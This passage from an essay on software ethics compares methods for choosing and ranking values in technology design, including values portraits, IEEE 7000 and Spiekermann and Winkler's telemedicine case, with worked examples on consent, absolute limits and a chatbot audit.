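Like other appeals to fair agreement, Gabriel's methods rest on a moral premise, in this case that people are free and equal. But his approach fills the gap in the survey argument better than a count of stakeholders' values does, because it tests whether people have good reason to accept a principle from more than one position. He has since developed the approach in his talk *A Matter of Principle?* (2025). In the abstract, he criticises the ideas that AI should simply follow human intentions or be helpful, honest and harmless, and in the subtitle he describes alignment as "the fair treatment of claims".

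### Does imposing a value always wrong someone?

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine the worry that experts who choose an AI system's values impose them on everyone else. They agree that designers cannot justify their choice by proving it right, because people are unsure which moral views are correct. But they doubt that democratic procedures can easily provide a justification instead.

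They argue that a restriction in an AI system coerces users only if those users can't easily go elsewhere. An AI assistant that refuses to buy meat doesn't coerce someone who can use another assistant or walk to a shop, any more than a vegan supermarket does. If everyone had to shop through that assistant, the refusal might coerce them. Preventing such monopolies could remove much of the threat of coercion, whether experts or the public choose the values.

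Even where coercion is possible, democratic procedures have problems. They rest on moral assumptions that also need justifying, such as that everyone's vote should count equally. The principles that everyone accepts may also be too few to regulate an AI system, and adding more would again impose values on those who disagree. Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining expert judgement with public participation and safeguards against monopoly.

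Their point about choice usefully corrects the idea that every built-in value is an imposition. A meditation app can favour calmness without wronging people who would rather play a fast game. But competition protects users better than it protects anyone else. A courier did not choose the neighbourhood app and cannot switch to another, so it makes no difference to him that residents can choose from ten rival products.

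*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) says that democratic attempts to set values for AI face versions of Arrow's problem, and cites other work by the same authors for the stronger claim that a single system cannot align fairly with several stakeholders. Arrow's result alone doesn't support the stronger claim, because it concerns rules that have to work for any set of rankings, and people who disagree about most things may still agree that an app should not secretly sell their photographs.

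Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing ... quilt*, propose that designers treat lasting moral disagreement as normal and try to manage conflict. They want to let communities customise AI systems and to spread authority over those systems among several centres. This would suit many differences in manners, humour and taste. It would work less well for the residents who want alerts about strangers, because they could call their settings a local custom while the couriers bore the consequences. Gabriel had anticipated this kind of problem, arguing that technology may need built-in limits on oppressive or harmful practices, even where a society widely supports them.

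## How can a software team choose which values to promote?

A team that has accepted some limits on what its software may do still has to decide what the software is for. Its users, managers and programmers will hold more values than one product can promote, so the team needs to collect these values, choose among them and tell programmers what to build. Two methods cover most of these steps. One comes from the research that defined ethics as "societally-agreed moral expectations", and the other was developed alongside an engineering standard, IEEE 7000-2021.

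### Values portraits and the critical friend

Whittle and colleagues worked out their method in projects with non-profit organisations, each of which produced a software system in nine months. It has four steps:

1. Stakeholders and developers discuss Schwartz's values and choose the ones that matter to the project, rewording them if they like.
2. They refine each chosen value in a **values portrait**, a short structured text on what the value means in this project, and derive requirements from it.
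3. They record the value behind a requirement as the reason for it.
4. One member of the team acts as a **critical friend**, who objects when a design decision threatens an agreed value.

The portrait is necessary because a programmer can't tell what to build from a word like "reputation". In the Clasp project, around fifty autistic adults, carers and relatives helped design software for coping with social anxiety. Autistic people often calm themselves with a repetitive movement, such as pulling on a bracelet. A digital version of the bracelet could record when its owner was anxious, and location data and diary entries could help explain why.

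The participants wanted to share this information but were afraid to do so on social media. Their portrait expressed the value as "it won't embarrass me". The team therefore chose Diaspora over the well-known networks. Diaspora spreads data across independently run servers and lets people use invented names.

The team also required that users be able to view and change the data collected about them, explaining that users should feel in control when reacting to stress. A programmer who saw only the requirement could satisfy it with a page hidden deep in the settings. If she also knew the reason, she would understand that someone may need to find that page while anxious.

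In the Patchworks project, the developers' values conflicted with those of the stakeholders. The team worked with homeless people and a local charity to provide up-to-date information on health services and temporary accommodation. It designed a small radio-tag device that people could use at public stations at any hour. The developers wanted novelty, while the homeless participants hoped for trust, respect and more control over their lives. The charity needed something much more ordinary, such as a new website.

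A website was outside the project's scope, so the team put the charity in touch with a local web developer and continued with the device. This was sensible, but it depended on finding an outsider who could help. Without one, the team would have had to decide whether its interest in the device justified leaving the charity's need unmet, and the method has no rule for that decision.

The critical friend's role has a similar gap, because this person defends the values the group has agreed on, not those that nobody in the room mentioned. The people missing from the room are often the hardest to invite. *REConnect* (2025) criticises existing value-based methods for assuming that a team can formally identify and schedule its stakeholders. It recommends building relationships in a community first and staying in contact after delivery.

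### Value-based engineering and IEEE 7000

Value-based engineering is a longer process that relies more on ethical theory. Spiekermann and Winkler describe it in their article *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*. Sarah Spiekermann was also vice-chair of the project that wrote the IEEE 7000 standard for the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, and the main author of the standard's first drafts. An international version followed in November 2022 (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2022).

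Zimmermann, Stocker and Kapferer, in *Bringing Ethical Values into Agile Software Engineering*, list the standard's five processes. In plain terms, a team has to:

1. describe the planned system and the setting in which people will use it;
2. gather values and rank them;
3. turn the chosen values into ethical value requirements, which can apply to the software or to the organisation;
4. work out what could prevent the system from meeting those requirements, and design against it;
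5. keep a record of the decisions and the reasons for them.

Spiekermann and Winkler tried their approach with a telemedicine start-up. Patients would talk to a general practitioner by video, and the practitioner would refer them to specialists whom other doctors had rated highly. To gather values, the researchers used three questions, each based on an ethical theory:

- What good and bad consequences could the system have for the people it affects? (Utilitarianism)
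- How could widespread use of the system change people's character? (Virtue ethics)
- Which of these values are so important that you would want a universal law to protect them? (Duty ethics)

The method also requires a question from a philosophical tradition of the region where the system will run, but the researchers left that question out in this case.

The company's business plan had mentioned 12 values, including efficiency and convenience. The three questions produced 253 possible benefits and 214 possible harms. Shy patients might find it easier to ask about delicate matters, for example, but others might lie to get a quick sick note. Doctors might also become competitive and dishonest if they rated one another.

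A "value expert" then spent several days sorting these 467 ideas into 14 groups, each centred on a core value. The privacy group included data security, anonymity and patients' control over their records. The expert chose the core values by counting how often people raised them. Spiekermann and Winkler warn that counting can miss an essential value that few people mention, so the expert should also use her own judgement and check the result with the participants.

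### How managers rank the values

Under the standard, senior managers take part in the ranking. Winkler (2023), in *A Concept for Evaluating Value-oriented Frameworks in Software Engineering*, lists the seven criteria they have to consider:

- whether stakeholders agree that the system is good for society and avoids unnecessary harm;
- whether it uses anyone merely as a means;
- whether the managers can take responsibility for the ranking under their own principles;
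- whether it respects the company's ethical principles;
- whether it fits the business mission;
- whether it preserves the environment as far as possible;
- how it compares with outside ethical and legal frameworks.

These seven criteria are not equally important. Using people merely as a means wrongs them, whereas a poor fit with the business mission may make a system a bad investment. A manager who gives all seven equal weight could let a good fit with the mission make up for wronging people.

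If the criteria do not settle the order, the standard offers five principles from the German philosopher Max Scheler. A value ranks higher if it lasts longer, is harder to divide, matters more for its own sake, brings deeper satisfaction and depends less on the particular thing or person that has it. Spiekermann and Winkler use this idea to rank respect among doctors above the efficiency of a database.

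Scheler's principles are a poor guide to what a team owes people. Many people value beauty for its own sake, while data security matters mainly because of what it protects, so his principle that ends rank above means would put beauty above security. But a company that spends its budget on a beautiful screen and leaves patients' records exposed has its priorities wrong, because it owes patients security and doesn't owe them beauty.

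In the telemedicine case, the researchers recommended prioritizing knowledge sharing among doctors. The chief executive chose equality instead, so that patients without money or insurance could also find good specialists. This choice affected the whole product, because knowledge sharing would have required a secure platform where doctors could discuss cases, whereas equality needed only a simple help desk that referred patients quickly.

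The participants warned that the service would fail without doctors' support. The company later spent a year negotiating with doctors' associations, which refused to cooperate, and the chief executive dropped the idea of ranking doctors. This is some evidence that the questions can expose a problem early, but it is only one case, reported by the people who designed the method.

### From a value to a requirement

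Once the managers have chosen, the team adds what experts and the law know about each value and writes requirements that programmers and staff can follow. For informed consent in the telemedicine service, Spiekermann and Winkler suggest four:

- Patients get a meaningful description, in language they can understand, of what happens to their data.
- They give their consent voluntarily.
- They can easily refuse.
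- The service takes steps to prevent them from agreeing to something they do not understand.

The team should also set a minimum standard for each requirement. Otherwise a company can claim that users consented because they clicked a button under twenty pages of legal text. Some requirements need no programming. To serve equality, the start-up would have had to persuade specialists to treat poor patients at an affordable price, since a database of doctors who turn these patients away would be useless to them.

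The team records all of this in an "ethical value register", which links each requirement to its value and names the managers who approved the ranking. If no one will sign, Spiekermann and Winkler consider that a good reason to rethink the decision. They also expect some companies to decide not to build the product.

Even with such methods, turning values into requirements is difficult. *Designing Value-Based Platforms* (2026) cites a recent systematic review that found only two studies of how to do it.

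### Should a team start from a list?

Whittle's team started from Schwartz's list, but value-based engineering starts with open questions. In *The 10 Principles of Value-based Engineering*, Spiekermann (2023) argues that lists are counterproductive at the start because people try to fit the project to the list. She recalls a military team that used a European checklist for trustworthy AI and struggled to find privacy or well-being issues in a fighter jet. Another team focused so much on privacy that it overlooked the practical help and convenience its retail customers wanted.

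Her figures seem to support asking open questions. In three case studies at her institute, conventional product plans covered four to seven values, while people who used the ethical theories each identified 16 to 19. Each person also identified about ten possible harms using the theories, while the product plans included almost none. But that last difference is unsurprising, because a product plan is a schedule for building things and would not normally include objections to them.

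*Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* gives more detail. Its 71 participants were master's students in information systems, many with work experience. They applied the three theories to a bike courier app, a smart teddy bear or a telemedicine platform and came up with 1,471 ideas, of which 1,264 concerned values or virtues:

| Theory | Ideas about values or virtues | What it added |
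|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 583 | The most ideas, including many about economic and technical values |
| Virtue ethics | 386 | 44 of the 47 virtues identified, such as patience and courage |
| Duty ethics | 295 | The largest share of values that matter for their own sake, such as freedom and equality |

The participants always answered the question about duty last, so its lower total may partly reflect tiredness or a lack of new ideas. More than half of them mentioned privacy in that answer, which suggests that some were repeating a familiar concern.

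The researchers grouped the ideas into 113 values and compared them with 11 themes from the 84 documents on AI ethics that Gabriel also cites. For each product, the participants covered almost all of the themes and added many other values. However, none of them worked from a list, so the study cannot show whether a team with a list would have done worse. Comparing specific values with broad themes also exaggerates how much the documents leave out.

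The open questions were poor at bringing out environmental values. Across all three products, participants identified only one, a greener city with more bikes and fewer cars. Nobody mentioned the waste that a discarded electronic teddy bear might create. Sustainability is one of the 11 themes on the published list, so a quick look at the list would have reminded participants to consider it.

It is therefore best to ask open questions first and then check the answers against a list of values. Spiekermann's view allows for this, since she regards the values on such lists as "hygiene factors" that any decent system needs. The standard also has an optional catalogue of values that a team can use for this check.

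### Required, allowed or ruled out

A long collection of values does not tell a team which ones it has to serve. Value-based engineering deals with this partly through its question about duty and by treating law and human rights agreements as outer limits, while the portrait method has no separate step for it. A team using either method can add one by sorting what it might do into three groups:

- **Required:** someone could rightly complain if the team did not do it, even if nobody had asked for it.
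- **Allowed:** the team wrongs nobody by doing it or by leaving it out.
- **Ruled out:** doing it would wrong someone, however many people wanted it.

The team has to sort specific actions, because the same value can lead to actions in different groups, as novelty does in Patchworks. For the three projects, the result might look like this:

| Project | Possible action | Group | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
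| Clasp | Share anxiety records only if the user agrees | Required | The records reveal private facts about health and movements |
| Clasp | Use Diaspora | Allowed | Another network with the same protections would do |
| Patchworks | Tell homeless users honestly what the device can do | Required | They may rely on it to find a bed for the night |
| Patchworks | Try a new kind of device | Allowed | Developers may enjoy novelty if users are not worse off |
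| Patchworks | Keep an unreliable device in use because it is interesting | Ruled out | Users would pay for the developers' enjoyment |
| Telemedicine | Shorten the wait for an appointment | Allowed | It is a benefit that the company can choose to offer |
| Telemedicine | Sell patients' diagnoses without their consent | Ruled out | Patients disclosed them to get medical help |

Teams need to take particular care with trust. The developers owed the homeless participants honesty and a device that worked as promised, but they could not owe them a feeling of trust.

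People will disagree about some cases. One person may think that a private start-up owes uninsured patients only fair treatment, while another may think that any health service has a duty to include them. The team can learn what its society expects from surveys and laws, but it also needs reasons, since a widely held value can still be unjustified. If the disagreement persists, it makes sense to be stricter where a mistake would cause serious or lasting harm, such as revealing a patient's diagnosis, than where the company could easily fix it, such as an ugly screen.

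### A design that wins on points and fails on consent

Suppose the photo-app company wants to offer automatic editing suggestions, which improve if the software learns from users' photos. The team considers three designs. The first uses every photo without asking. The second uses photos only from users who agree when asked. The third processes photos entirely on the user's phone, so the company never receives them.

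The team gives each value a weight, scores each design from 0 to 10, multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results:

| Value | Weight | Use every photo | Ask first | Stay on the phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 4 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Ease of use | 3 | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Privacy | 2 | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| Novelty | 1 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| **Weighted total** | | **73** | **67** | **66** |

The design that uses every photo wins by six points, but the team should have ruled it out before adding up the scores. The team had already agreed to use a person's photos only with her consent, and under this design it would never ask for that consent.

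A manager might suggest giving privacy more weight instead. If the team raises privacy's weight to 3 and lowers creativity's to 3, the design that uses every photo falls to 65 points, the one that asks first stays at 67, and the one that stays on the phone wins with 71. But if the engineers then improve the first design until it scores 10 on everything except privacy, its total rises to 73 and it wins again, even though it still doesn't ask users for permission.

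This can happen because, when scores are added up, a high score on one value can make up for a low score on any other. If a woman did not agree to the company's use of her pictures, better editing for other people does not give the company her permission. The team could give consent so large a weight that no other score could outweigh it, but that weight would then be a hidden limit. Stating the limit openly is simpler and makes it easier to check.

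Winkler describes a similar sequence of steps proposed by the philosopher Ibo van de Poel. A team first sets minimum levels for its moral obligations, then looks for new designs that serve the remaining values better, and finally chooses among the acceptable options.

Airport scanners illustrate the middle step. In Spiekermann's account, early full-body scanners showed passengers' intimate details, and privacy seemed to conflict with security. Manufacturers then replaced the image of the body with a stick figure. Passengers still had to raise their hands as if under arrest, until a competitor built a scanner that let them keep their hands down. A team that had simply traded privacy against security would have missed these improvements.

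For the photo app, the first design is ruled out, and the other two are only one point apart. The scores are rough guesses, so one point is no reason to prefer either. The team can instead look for a way to improve one of them. Under the second design, a user may agree to share a picture that also shows friends who were never asked. Blurring the friends' faces on the phone before sending the picture would be fairer to them and might reduce quality only a little.

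The team can record its choice in a format that Zimmermann and colleagues propose for user stories, the short descriptions of features that many programmers work from. A normal user story names a user, what she wants to do and the benefit. Their version adds the values that the feature promotes and those that the team accepts it will reduce. For the photo app, the team could list ease of use as a reduced value, since users have to answer a question first, but it could not list consent, which it has no right to reduce.

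### What speaks against absolute limits

Limits can also lead to bad decisions, because a rule that sounds good in general can have terrible results in a situation that the people who wrote it did not foresee. Spiekermann and Winkler imagine a household robot whose only rule is to tell the truth. When the police come looking for a dissident the family is hiding from an oppressive government, the robot tells them where he is.

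Limits can conflict with one another too. Suppose a telemedicine company never gives out a patient's address without her consent, and a patient collapses during a video call. The doctor should send an ambulance, but the patient cannot consent to sharing her address. According to Winkler, the standard suggests that dilemmas may be easier to solve if a team distinguishes a system's default behaviour from exceptions. The company could let its doctors give the emergency services a patient's address when her life is in danger and she cannot answer.

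An exception needs to be narrow, or the rule will prohibit almost nothing. "Except to protect a patient's life" covers very few cases, while "except to improve our service" would cover nearly anything the company wanted to do with the data.

Absolute rules are also difficult to apply to risk. No company can guarantee that its records will never leak, so a ban on any risk of a leak would prevent it from keeping records at all. Nor can a team guarantee that everyone who consents understands what they are agreeing to, because some users will misunderstand even a clear explanation. The photo-app team could make one part of its rule absolute, so that no photo leaves the phone unless the user has said yes. It could also require that at least 95 of 100 test users, for example, correctly explain what they have agreed to. Up to five could still misunderstand, so the app should also make it easy to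 withdraw consent and have the photos deleted.

If a team sets too many limits, it may find that no design meets them all. Sometimes that is the right result, and the team should drop the project. In other cases, the team may have mistaken a preference for a duty. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* warns that people can treat profit, growth or innovation as moral principles merely because their company does. A manager who says that the app "must" grow by 20% a year has set a business target, which the team can miss without wronging anyone.

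These objections are reasons to keep limits few, specific and open to revision, but they do not justify returning to a single total. The robot went wrong by following a badly written rule, and a scoring system with badly chosen weights could have led it to betray the dissident just as easily. The team should change a limit because it has found a case where the limit would wrong someone, and before it knows which design the change would favour.

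### Recent uses of the standard

*The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (Motnikar, Baum and colleagues, 2025) applied the standard's concepts to a product already in use. A large European public employment service had launched a careers chatbot built on ChatGPT in early 2024, and the public soon criticised it for false information and biased answers. The researchers had logs of 16,908 sessions from February and March 2024. They screened the 1,863 most relevant conversations and closely examined 187 that raised ethical concerns, containing 593 chatbot outputs.

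They identified nine core values and 32 ways the outputs went against them. For example, an incorrect answer went against truthfulness. The chatbot suggested a wide variety of careers, which formally avoided discrimination, but its recommendations still subtly reinforced gender stereotypes. It would have met a requirement to "offer diverse careers" despite this problem.

The study cannot show how often the chatbot failed, because the researchers selected conversations likely to contain problems. They also judged the effects on users from the logs. Still, they found specific faults that the service could correct, and a team could examine a small trial in the same way before releasing a product publicly.

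IEEE Europe's *IEEE 7000 in practice* describes an earlier stage of development. The consultancy msg Plaut, which is building a business system with an AI assistant for Austria's largest private education provider, held workshops based on the standard. Its head of requirements engineering reports that these helped to identify risks and build trust with the client's works council, which represents employees. She gives no figures, and the consultancy has an interest in presenting its work well. WU Vienna's *Digital Humanism Starts with Good IT Design* reports that BMW and UNICEF tested the standard successfully. It also gives no figures, and the university has a similar interest because Spiekermann works there.

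Other researchers are trying to automate part of the work. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) turns values into social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements that a program can check for conflicts, and tries this on a network of medical sensors that patients wear. A program might detect that one rule requires the system to alert a carer while another requires it to keep the same reading private, but people would still have to decide which rule should take priority.

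### What nobody has tested

There is no good evidence yet that either method leads to better finished software. Winkler pointed out in 2023 that nobody had built the same software in parallel with different methods and compared the results. Whittle and colleagues call their research exploratory, and they had no comparison project in which a similar team worked without portraits or a critical friend. Zimmermann and colleagues tried their user stories on two of their own projects and on an invented delivery service, in a half-day workshop.

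In an experiment, Winkler asked 293 people, most of them students, what the makers of a navigation app should never forget. Different groups answered in terms of goals, needs, user requirements or one of two definitions of values. Under one definition, used in IEEE 7000, values exist regardless of what anyone thinks of them. People given this definition produced fewer requirements about what the app should do than people who answered in terms of goals or user requirements. Talking about values may therefore give programmers less to work with at first. But the experiment tested only the wording of one question about an imaginary app, without the later steps that turn values into requirements.

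Success is also hard to measure, because one user may appreciate the control an app gives her while another never notices it. Spiekermann and Winkler therefore recommend collecting people's experiences, and suggest judging a team's "ethical maturity" by how many of its core values it addressed in the design. That number measures the team's effort, so the photo-app company could fill in every line of its register and still have users who do not know where their pictures go.

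Some results are easier to measure, such as how many users can explain what they agreed to or how many complaints about false charges a company receives. Researchers could give the same brief to several dozen teams, randomly choose which of them use a method, and have outsiders examine the finished products without knowing which teams used it. The other teams would need the same extra time to think about possible harms. Otherwise, a better result might come mostly from the extra time rather than from portraits, ethical theories or registers.
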